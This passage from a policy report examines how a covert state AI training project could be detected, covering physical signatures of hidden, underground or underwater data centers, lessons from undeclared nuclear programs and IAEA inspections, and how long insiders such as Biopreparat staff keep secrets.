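### How false alarms add up

A 2023 survey of the data center industry, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers larger than 10 MW worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 larger than 0.1 MW. The first range is probably too low, according to the survey, because it omits many companies' private facilities and many Chinese sites. Suppose, for illustration, that one hidden cluster exists and that a test flags it 95 percent of the time but also flags 5 percent of ordinary data centers. A second test is equally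 accurate, and its errors are independent of the first's.

| | Sites above 10 MW | Sites above 0.1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data centers | 335 to 1,325 | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| False alarms after one test | 17 to 66 | 500 to 1,500 |
| False alarms after both tests | 1 to 3 | 25 to 75 |
| Chance that both tests flag the hidden cluster | 90% | 90% |

Two decent tests leave a handful of suspected sites among large data centers, few enough for inspectors to visit, but dozens among small ones. The example makes the search look easier than it would be, because it assumes that the tests work as well on a small cluster as on a large one and counts only data centers. Aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW.

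Satellite pictures and electricity records are a good pair of tests because they measure different things, and a building that looks ordinary may still draw an odd amount of power. Two tests that both depend on the cooling equipment would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second would remove far fewer false alarms. Electricity records require the cooperation of the state under inspection, however, and a site that generates its own electricity may not appear in them.

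### Underground and disguised sites

A data center built underground is hidden from view, but it still needs power and cooling, and its heat has to leave the site. A large excavation also produces rubble and traffic. Scher and Thiergart note that governments already use several geophysical methods to detect underground construction. But a hole for a data center can look much like one for a mine, a metro line or an ordinary military bunker, so detecting the work would not by itself show what it was for.

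A running data center's compressors and fans shake the ground slightly. Koopmanschap and Barten think seismic sensors could detect these vibrations where cameras can't see, but only if the sensors are nearby. They regard the sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, since nobody can spread them across a whole country, and note that damping the vibrations could defeat them.

Plan A describes a hypothetical covert Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric dam and concludes that it would probably fail. Other states know where large dams are, and there are far fewer of them than industrial buildings.

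Teague and colleagues say an ordinary industrial building would be easier to use than a mine, because deliveries and staff movements attract little attention at an industrial building. They think disguised and underground sites may be easier to detect than underwater ones once built, but harder to notice during construction. A state could also put an undeclared cluster inside a declared data center, where heavy power use and cooling are normal. Baker and colleagues suggest checking such a data center against its design, as nuclear inspectors do with the facilities they inspect, which could reveal a hidden room.

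### Underwater sites

Existing underwater data centers are very small. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020. It used 240 kilowatts, and its servers failed about an eighth as often as those on land. Microsoft has since ended the project. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules off Hainan, and in May 2026 it opened a partly submerged facility near Shanghai that was using 2.3 megawatts.

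Teague and colleagues consider what it would take to train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed. The cluster would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 capsules, each more powerful than any that outsiders have verified on the seabed. Existing undersea cables could carry the electricity, and the water would provide the cooling. The worst problem is repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians on land can often fix such faults by cleaning or reseating a cable, but they can't do that inside a sealed capsule. A state could install a great deal of spare equipment instead, but this would be very expensive and take a lot of time.

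Whether satellites could see the heat depends mainly on how fast the water moves. The rise in temperature is roughly

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × d)

where P is the heat released, c is the heat that warms a cubic meter of water by one degree (about 4.2 million joules), v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the cluster and d is the depth of water through which the heat mixes. For 150 MW in a lake, with a current of half a centimeter per second, a width of 300 meters and mixing through 35 meters of water, the rise is about 0.7°C. In summer, when only the top 10 meters mix, it is about 2.4°C. Sea temperatures naturally vary by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in relatively stable basins, so the lake site might stand out. In most open coastal water the current is strong enough to make the rise smaller than that variation, and Teague and colleagues consider thermal detection there unlikely.

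Sound travels better, but its source is hard to identify. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and a floating sensor could detect the hum of such a cluster from roughly 5 to 20 kilometers away. The sensor would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, offshore platforms and wind farms make the same hum. A small robotic submarine would probably have to map the seabed with sonar to confirm that the source was a data center, and both sides would need to have agreed to that in advance.

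Construction of a seabed data center would be much easier to spot. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables that a cluster would need. Most broadcast their position, and radar satellites can pick out a ship that has switched its transmitter off. Few shipyards can make pressure-resistant hulls, and those that can are well known. These checks would miss a cable laid before monitoring began, although repair ships would probably keep returning to the site. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat is less likely to choose the seabed than a mine or an ordinary building, and their figures on repairs support this.

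### Many small sites

A state could also spread its chips across many small sites instead of building a large one. MIRI's draft agreement requires monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. It also covers smaller groups that work together over a network, but that rule is hard to enforce because the owner of one group can deny any link to the others. Each small group would draw only about 20 kilowatts, a fifth as much as the smallest facility in the table of sizes, so neither satellites nor power records would help find it.

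MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this weakness. A MIRI researcher reviewed experiments on training over slow connections and built a simulator to predict how well the method would work at untested scales. In response, MIRI added a memory limit to its draft. Any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would now need monitoring even if its computing power was below the computing limit. By MIRI's estimate, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and multiplies the number of sites needed by five, to tens of thousands.

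MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret, mostly for reasons other than physical signs. Parties would have located nearly all the chips at the start, technicians would have to visit every site and one of them might talk, and an inspection of one site could turn up evidence of the others. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because 20,000 sites with five H100-equivalents each would use 100,000, which is below the range that Plan A estimates a Chinese effort could divert without unambiguous evidence. The case then depends mostly on the technicians (see "Whether insiders would reveal it"). The cost estimate is also uncertain, because it extrapolates from much smaller experiments.

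### What AI could add to the search

A program can examine far more images than human analysts can, and repeat the search every week. It could compare new images of each industrial building with older ones, check the building's power use against what its owner claims to make there, and search customs records and contracts for unusual orders. A furniture factory that had bought transformers and chillers for 50 MW would deserve a closer look. Combining these records would give searchers the second, independent test in the example above.

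Automated detection of data centers is "primarily conceptual at present", according to the Federation of American Scientists, because a program would need a large collection of images to learn from and would have to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. Data center designs also vary between companies and countries, so a program trained on openly operated American sites might fail on a Chinese one, and would be even less reliable on a building designed to look like something else.

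Electricity readings can reveal more than pictures about what the chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a program that recognizes the regular rhythm of a training run in a data center's power use, but someone must first attach a meter to the power supply.

Better software would shorten the list of suspected sites but would not prove what any of them contains. From outside, a hall full of AI chips can look the same as one that stores a bank's records, and a government accused based on a probability score could deny the charge. Only a visit would settle the matter, which is why Baker and colleagues expect satellite images and open sources to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites (see "What undeclared nuclear sites show about inspection").

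Someone would also have to search for hidden data centers before any inspectorate exists. In a 2026 report on AI systems that automate AI research, IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to find foreign computing and learn how it is being used. They would combine intercepted communications, human sources, satellite pictures, infrared sensing and chip accounting. IFP compares this to how the agencies track nuclear material to support the IAEA's investigations. It adds that the two governments might want a deal before devices for checking declared data centers are ready, in which case much of the checking would have to rely on intelligence.

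Intercepted communications would help mainly by exposing what people say about the project. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network, where an outside eavesdropper cannot see it. The search would also be easier for China than for the United States. In Memphis, a public utility announced how much power Colossus would receive and marked the substations on a satellite picture, so Chinese analysts could learn a good deal about it without spying. American analysts can't count on a Chinese utility to publish such details.

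## What undeclared nuclear sites show about inspection

Satellite pictures, power records and chip counts can narrow a search to a few suspicious buildings, but someone then has to go inside. Nuclear inspectors have been trying to enter such buildings since 1991, often against the host country's wishes.

Before then, inspectors mostly missed what governments hid. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as countries without them: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Inspectors' own measurements were the first to expose the violation in only one of these states, North Korea. Baker, who later led the RAND paper on AI verification, explains that the IAEA's standard agreements concentrated on known facilities. Some experts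 say the original negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plant and thought most states could not build the whole production chain alone, though Baker notes that these experts offer little evidence. If this account is right, plans for AI agreements now rest partly on the same two assumptions, applied to chips instead of uranium.

### Six hidden projects

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosion. Enrichment raises that share, usually in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and chemists then have to separate it from the fuel. In all six cases below, the IAEA was already inspecting something else in the country.

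| Case and year of exposure | What the state hid | Years hidden | What exposed it | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Uranium enrichment | About 9 | A lost war, a defector and forced inspections | Small amounts of low-enriched uranium |
| North Korea, 1992 | Extra plutonium | 1 to 3 | Inspectors' samples | Perhaps enough for one or two bombs |
| Iran (Natanz), 2002 | Centrifuge plant | About 2; centrifuge research, 17 | An exile opposition group | Pilot hall nearly ready |
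| Libya, 2003 | Centrifuges and a bomb design | About 8 | Intelligence on its suppliers | A few test machines |
| Syria (Al Kibar), 2007 | Reactor | About 6 | Israeli and American intelligence | Nearly complete |
| Iran (Fordow), 2009 | Second centrifuge plant | About 3 | Western intelligence | Halls without centrifuges |

Iraq hid some of its nuclear weapons work at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad, which inspectors visited about twice a year to check reactor fuel. In other buildings there, Iraqi engineers were enriching uranium with large electromagnets. Inspectors did not routinely enter those buildings because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council let inspectors go anywhere in the country. A defector described the magnets, and in June inspectors photographed trucks hauling them away from a military site while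 Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. By most later estimates, Iraq had been between one and a few years from a first bomb. In 1990 it had also begun a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel that inspectors were checking, but the war stopped it.

In North Korea the evidence came from a laboratory. In May 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all of it in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant with cloths and took samples of the plutonium and the waste. One form, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about fourteen years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then gives the date:

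americium-241 / plutonium-241 = e^(0.0485t) − 1

where t is the number of years since separation. The ratio is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. Samples from a single separation should all give the same age, but these pointed to several separations between 1989 and 1991. North Korea therefore had more plutonium than it admitted, although the samples could not show whether the excess was grams or kilograms. Inspectors asked to see two undeclared sites that, judging by American satellite pictures, might hold the missing waste. North Korea called the sites military, refused, and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. A deal in 1994 froze the program without settling the question, and in 2006 the country tested a bomb. The inspectors had caught the lie within months, but other governments could not agree on a response that worked.

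Inspectors arrived at Natanz in February 2003, six months after the exiles' announcement. The pilot hall held about 160 finished centrifuges, and the underground halls were meant for some 50,000. Iran replied that it had not yet been obliged to report the plant. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes the original rule, under which a state normally had to submit a new facility's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But Iran had broken other rules by testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium at a workshop in Tehran. It rebuilt the workshop's rooms before letting inspectors take samples with cloths, which still picked up enriched uranium.

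Iran's Fordow plant is inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, days before the American, French and British leaders announced that their intelligence agencies had been watching it for years. Putting the plant underground had not kept it secret from those agencies, but nothing suggests that inspectors would have found it on their own.

Libya bought its nuclear program from a network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 officials seized a cargo of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was already in secret talks with both governments. He renounced the program that December and invited inspectors in. Inspectors had already been checking a research reactor near Tripoli for years without noticing the purchases.

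Syria's reactor took the longest to confirm. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, and the United States gave the IAEA its evidence seven months later. By then Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. It allowed inspectors to visit once, in June 2008, but did not let them return after they found particles of processed uranium. Baker recounts that Syria had also bought large quantities of the mineral barite, which it said was for shielding hospital treatment rooms from radiation, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria stopped the deliveries after the bombing. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

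The question stayed open until Bashar al-Assad's government fell and its successor let inspectors return in August 2026. At Al Kibar they confirmed that the cooling equipment was consistent with a reactor, and at a second site they found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, 55 tons of it in fuel rods (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*). Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thinks the reactor could have produced material for nuclear weapons. The agency treats ten tons of natural uranium as the raw material for one bomb, so Syria had hidden enough for seven bombs.

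Syria's new government told the agency about the second site only in July 2026. According to the Vietnamese outlet Soha's *Hàng tấn uranium hé lộ hoạt động hạt nhân bí mật*, this is probably a site whose entrances Israel bombed in late 2024. If so, Israel knew of it at least a year and a half before Syria disclosed it. Baker considers tips from intelligence services irreplaceable for finding undeclared nuclear sites, but no nuclear treaty obliges those services to share what they know.

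Tips can also be wrong. In early 2003 the United States claimed that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. Inspectors in Iraq found no evidence of this and showed that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. The United States invaded anyway, and its own search teams later agreed with the inspectors. Under an AI agreement, most accusations would come from rival governments, so independent inspections could be as useful for clearing a state as for catching a violation.

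### What inspectors gained after Iraq

The failure in Iraq persuaded governments to give the IAEA stronger powers. Most of them are in the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that the agency's board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare many places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, certain research laboratories and the other buildings on a nuclear site. Concealing a workshop is therefore a breach, even if inspectors can't show what it was for.

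Inspectors can usually visit these places with 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to go elsewhere in the country, but there they may at first only take samples. They may look around or measure radiation only if the samples don't settle the question. A state that says it cannot let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way, for example at a neighboring site.

A separate change closed the gap that Iran had used at Natanz by requiring states to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. An AI agreement would also have to settle when the duty to declare begins. If it began only when a state switched on a data center's chips, the state could legally build the data center in secret.

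Environmental sampling, the method that caught North Korea, became routine. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the uranium isotopes in single particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across. A particle whose uranium is 20 percent uranium-235 must have come from an enrichment plant. Particles settle in cracks and ducts, where cleaners may miss them.

The method worked again in Iran, which was applying the Additional Protocol at the time. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors visited three places that Iran had never declared and found man-made uranium particles at each (IAEA, 2025). Iran had extensively cleaned up a fourth, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran. According to Malaya's *Damning IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, the agency concluded that Iran had conducted secret experiments at three of the four sites and had kept material or contaminated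 equipment from those experiments at the other site until 2018. The experiments ended in the early 2000s, so some of the particles had survived about seventeen years.

Baker finds no known major failure of inspection in states that had accepted the protocol, but calls inspection there nearly untested, because Iran is the only such state known to have pursued a weapons program. If inspectors have caught all n of n violations, the upper limit on their chance of missing any one violation is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95 percent confidence. That limit is 14 percent for twenty violations and 45 percent for five. For one violation it is 95 percent, so the perfect record is almost no evidence that inspectors would catch the next attempt.

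### Why governments seldom demand entry

The IAEA could demand access to undeclared places even before the Additional Protocol. Its standard agreements allow a special inspection when the information a state has provided is not enough. The agency is known to have used this power only twice. In 1992 Romania's new government asked for a special inspection to expose what the old regime had done, and in 1993 North Korea refused one.

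North Korea's reaction helps explain why the agency has not demanded a special inspection since. Demanding one amounts to an accusation. If the state refuses, the agency has to go to the Security Council, which may do nothing, and the state may leave the treaty. The agency did not demand one in Syria after 2008, although some governments wanted it to. In states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, the agency rarely needs a special inspection, since an ordinary visit gives similar access without the accusation.

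The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further by letting any party demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory, with no right of refusal. No government is known to have used this power, even against Syria, whose chemical declaration inspectors doubted for years. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and it risks a challenge in return. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused government has removed the evidence, that government can claim the inspection proved its innocence. After nearly thirty years without a challenge, the first one would also look like a grave diplomatic step. Most governments have preferred to raise their suspicions privately.

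| Type of inspection | Who can start it | What can stop it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The agency | The state's refusal, which can lead to the Security Council | One invited, one refused |
| Additional Protocol visit | The agency | At some places, the state may offer another way to answer the question | Routine |
| Chemical challenge inspection | Any party | A vote against it by three quarters of the executive council within 12 hours | None known |
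| Inspection under the full nuclear test ban | Any party | Fewer than 30 of 51 council members in favor | Treaty not in force |

A challenge inspection is also slow for finding computers. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. It has to start recording vehicles leaving the site 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country, so it has about a day to remove equipment unrecorded. A cluster of 100,000 H100s fills 12,500 servers of eight chips each, and workers would have to remove more than 500 an hour. A small crew could load the 125 servers of a 1,000-chip cluster onto trucks in an afternoon. In either case, technicians would need only minutes to erase the evidence of what the chips had been used to train.

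Annual quotas could make an inspection request seem less like an accusation. Three missile treaties allowed American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors between 10 and 28 visits a year, and neither side had to justify its choices. Those visits covered only declared sites, but an AI agreement could give each party a fixed number of visits to undeclared buildings. In the earlier example of a search with two tests, between 1 and 3 innocent data centers above 10 MW remained under suspicion, and between 25 and 75 when the search included small ones. At 20 visits a year, inspectors could check the first group in a few weeks, but the second might take almost four years. Governments would still worry that a rival might use its quota to visit air bases, so the agreement would also need rules on what inspectors may see inside.

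### Iran since June 2025

On May 31, 2025, the IAEA sent its members a full assessment of the old sites in Iran. It concluded that the sites had been part of a structured secret program that sometimes used undeclared uranium (Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material*, 2025). Iran has long denied seeking a bomb. On June 12, more than twenty years after the original work, the agency's board found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared sites.

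Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors were due to visit it on June 13 (Libnanews' *Iran*, 2026). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, so the visit never took place. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is. American aircraft joined the attack on June 22, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. It agreed on new inspection procedures in September but canceled them in November. A second round of American and Israeli strikes began on February 28, 2026.

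By late 2026 inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites. During the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA estimates that before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten bombs by the agency's standard (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The agency no longer knows how much is left or where it all is. Early in 2026 it saw regular traffic in satellite pictures of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but it asked to go in and was not given access.

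An AI inspectorate could lose track of registered chips in the same way. If a state expelled the inspectors during a crisis, it could move the chips before anyone returned, leaving the register out of date. Cameras and location checks would help only while the state left them working.

Iran's reasons for keeping inspectors out also bear on AI. Its ambassador told the board that safe access to the bombed facilities was materially impossible (the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that, according to Grossi, no technical obstacle remains. In late November Iran's nuclear chief said that the agency cannot demand inspections under threat of attack while it refuses to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The attackers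 had their own intelligence, so nobody can say how much the declarations helped them. But Iran had declared at least seven of the facilities hit in June 2025, and another government could conclude that declaring its data centers would give attackers a list of targets. Coe and Vaynman describe this danger, in which access that deters cheating also makes an attack more attractive.

The agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The council is unlikely to act because Russia and China, which voted against the report, can veto any measure. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be even harder to enforce through the council, because each party could veto action against itself. The agreement would need its own penalties (see "What a hidden project could achieve, and what its discovery would change").

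### The cases nobody has found

The table of six projects includes only discovered ones, so it cannot show what share of secret programs are discovered. Seven known violators could be all that tried, or half of fourteen. The table also understates how long programs stay secret, because one that stays hidden for forty years cannot be listed until those years have passed.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs remain unknown. A government that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to tell others about it, and of the ten states that acquired one, all but Israel and South Africa disclosed it fairly promptly. Secret programs can also come to light when leaders or interests change, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya. The same has since happened in Syria.

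The first reason is weaker for AI. A state might want credit for a powerful system, but it could also use one quietly, to break into foreign networks or speed up weapons research, and would lose that advantage by announcing it. The second reason should apply equally to AI, but it may be decades before a new government takes power. Nuclear history may therefore lead us to overestimate how many hidden AI projects would come to light.

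### How well the comparison fits computing

The biggest difference is that AI training leaves less lasting physical evidence than nuclear work. Uranium particles were still evidence against Iran about seventeen years after the activity that produced them, but a wiped AI chip looks like any other used chip. Unless someone had installed monitoring equipment beforehand, inspectors who arrived after a training run would have to rely on electricity bills, archived satellite pictures, purchase orders and the memories of staff.

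Advanced AI chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because only a few companies can make them, while many countries mine uranium. Syria's 73 tons of uranium would form a block of less than four cubic meters. Stored chips give off no more heat than stored uranium, but they can't train anything until someone connects them to power. However, better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a dangerous system, while physics fixes the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.

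Power use and heat help inspectors more with large AI clusters, which resemble reactors in this respect, than with centrifuges, which use little electricity. The Al Kibar reactor was designed to release about 25 MW of heat, as much as 19,000 H100s, and its cooling equipment was among the evidence that survived the bombing and Syria's clearance of the site. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would release about five times as much heat, but one of 1,000 would be more like Fordow, a modest building that outsiders are unlikely to notice unless someone tells them where to look.

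Baker notes that states generally have no peaceful reason for a secret nuclear facility, so finding one is strong evidence of a violation. Finding an undeclared data center would be weaker evidence because it could have an innocent use. This is another reason to make the failure to declare it a violation in itself.

Nuclear programs were also slow enough for late discovery to be useful. Israel found the Syrian reactor after about six years and still destroyed it before it had made any plutonium. A new data center might take two years to build, and 32,000 H100s could then finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about ninety days, for a total of about 27 months. Of the four hidden plants in the table (Iraq's, Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar), only Natanz became public within that time, although intelligence agencies knew of Fordow well before they announced it. Converting an existing building would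 leave even less time for discovery.

Baker is nevertheless cautiously hopeful about rules for training on thousands of specialized chips. If researchers first develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what they process, Baker argues, the remaining difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear agreements overcame. The IAEA spent only about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker roughly estimates that checking AI chips in data centers would cost about the same or less. This comparison assumes that governments come to take the danger of AI as seriously as the nuclear one, which Baker thought in 2023 they did not yet do. It also covers declared sites much better than hidden ones, for which Baker's approach, like the IAEA's, relies heavily on intelligence.

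Baker also recommends starting with a limited system whose powers the parties can expand quickly, because all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. Governments moved to strengthen nuclear inspections only after Iraq had come close to a bomb, took six more years to approve the Additional Protocol, and left each state free to reject it. An AI agreement could avoid part of this delay by including the stronger inspection powers in its first text, to take effect once missing chips or satellite evidence passed a threshold the parties had set in advance.

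## Whether insiders would reveal it: Biopreparat and the staffing of an AI project

Even inspectors with strong powers have to know which building to enter, and in the nuclear cases a defector or an informant often told them. Anyone who works on a covert AI project could do the same. The largest known test of how long insiders keep such a secret is the Soviet biological weapons program. Its nominally civilian branch, Biopreparat, had 30,000 to 40,000 staff, and about fifteen years passed before one of them described it in detail to a foreign government.

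### A weapons program with a civilian front

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official text and receive other states' ratifications. Its leaders had already decided to expand their old weapons program with the new methods of genetic engineering. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) dates that decision to between 1969 and 1971. Zilinskas draws on his 2012 history with Milton Leitenberg, for which they interviewed about a dozen of the program's former scientists.

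Part of the push came from Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. He wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West's. Some of his former colleagues said that weapons did not interest him and that he used them to win funds and influence. A top secret order of 1971 gave military biotechnology high priority and called for creating Biopreparat. A second order, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave the government an innocent reason to build laboratories and train biologists.

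The agency for the microbiological industry set up Biopreparat in April 1974. Reserve officers ran it, and a directorate of the Defense Ministry controlled the whole weapons program. Some of Biopreparat's factories made civilian products but could switch to weapons in wartime. By 1988 it had about 40 facilities in 15 cities and controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics. It had good cover because it did so much real civilian work. A state could similarly hide an AI project inside a cloud computing company that serves real customers.

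Most staff knew only their own part of the work. Zilinskas reports that the program was classified more highly than nuclear weapons because the treaty was about to make it illegal, and that very few officers, even on the General Staff, knew of it when it began. The two volumes that researchers produced from interviews with former Soviet war planners in the early 1990s do not contain the word "biology" or "biological". Still, Biopreparat's scientists learned some of the military plans from officers they worked with, sometimes in informal settings.

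The KGB also gave scientists in the secret laboratories a reason to stay silent by telling them that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so their own country had to do the same. In fact, President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 book, Washington had made the lie easier to believe by running a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied a hidden American program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". Staff on a covert AI project would probably also hear that the other side was cheating, and they could not easily check whether this was true if the other side's military sites were closed to inspectors.

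### What outsiders learned, and when

The first serious evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 64 people. The laboratory belonged to the Defense Ministry, not to Biopreparat. Soviet officials said that the victims had eaten contaminated meat, and the KGB removed hospital records. Russian émigré newspapers reported the outbreak within a year, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow to explain it, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to investigate.

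Dozens of people died in a large city, yet outside experts disagreed about the cause for more than a decade while the Soviet government controlled the witnesses and the records. Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation to American audiences in 1988, and some scientists there, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk had secretly kept tissue samples, which later showed that victims had inhaled the spores. After the Soviet Union broke up, Meselson led a team that mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release and found that nearly all of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

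Western intelligence agencies did not make up for the lack of access. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on the program as "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only slightly better in the 1980s.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris in October 1989 (Zilinskas dates the defection to March). He described a far larger program than Western governments had suspected. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to open the sites, and in January 1991 British and American experts visited four of them. Pasechnik had told the visitors where to look, but the Soviet government had had more than a year to prepare. The experts found laboratories without equipment and spotless production tanks, and their hosts evaded questions.

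One of those hosts was Kanatzhan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, who later called himself Ken Alibek. In December 1991 he joined a return visit to former American weapons sites. By his own account, he saw that the American program had ended and that the KGB's briefings were false. He moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. The return visit had changed the mind of a man who knew almost everything about the Soviet program, which no inspection of a Soviet site had done. Mutual inspections under an AI agreement could also change insiders' minds, even if the inspectors found nothing.

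Historians accept Alibek's description of the organization he helped run more readily than his claims about events elsewhere. He suggested in his memoir that the Red Army had spread tularemia, an infectious disease, among German troops near Stalingrad in 1942. Erhard Geissler and other scholars reply that the disease was already common in the region and that neither army's records mention such an attack. Alibek also described long-range SS-18 missiles prepared for biological warheads, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that nobody ever completed or tested such a system. It would help an inspectorate to separate a defector's account of their own work from what they heard from others.

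Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, admitted as president of Russia in 1992 that the Soviet program had violated the convention, and he ordered it to stop. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites. Teams went to nonmilitary sites in 1993 and 1994, but the three governments could not agree on access to military ones, and the arrangement lapsed. Russian officials later went back to denying that an offensive program had ever existed. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas published their history, three military institutes remained closed to outsiders, and Russia had made it a crime to reveal information about the old program.

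The two men who exposed Biopreparat were among its most senior managers. Neither had an official channel for reporting a treaty violation, and their country let few scientists travel. The secret might have come out sooner if the treaty had provided such a channel or if staff could have gone abroad more freely. But thousands of people who knew at least part of it said nothing to foreigners until the state was falling apart.

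### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tries to put numbers on how long a group can keep a secret. His aim was to show that a faked moon landing would have come out by now, but the formula applies to any secret with a known number of keepers. In simplified form it is

L = 1 − exp(−Npt)

where L is the chance that the secret comes out, N is the number of people who know it, p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, and t is the number of years. Npt is the expected number of leaks, whether deliberate or accidental. A Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, points out that the original formula holds only if N stays constant. If it changes, the risks of the separate years have to be added up first.

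Grimes estimated p from three American secrets that came out: PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance program, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated; and a scandal over unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM, with all 30,000 of the agency's staff counted over six years, gives a p of 4.1 in a million, and Tuskegee gives almost the same figure. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives 245 in a million, about sixty times the PRISM figure.

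For 30,000 people over fifteen years, the simplified formula with the lowest p gives an 84 percent chance of exposure. The full version, which replaces Np with 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives 82 percent. The table uses the full version.

| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure at the lowest p | Chance at the highest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 15 | 82% | Over 99% |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 68% |
| 500 | 3 | 0.6% | 29% |
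| 50 | 3 | 0.06% | 4% |

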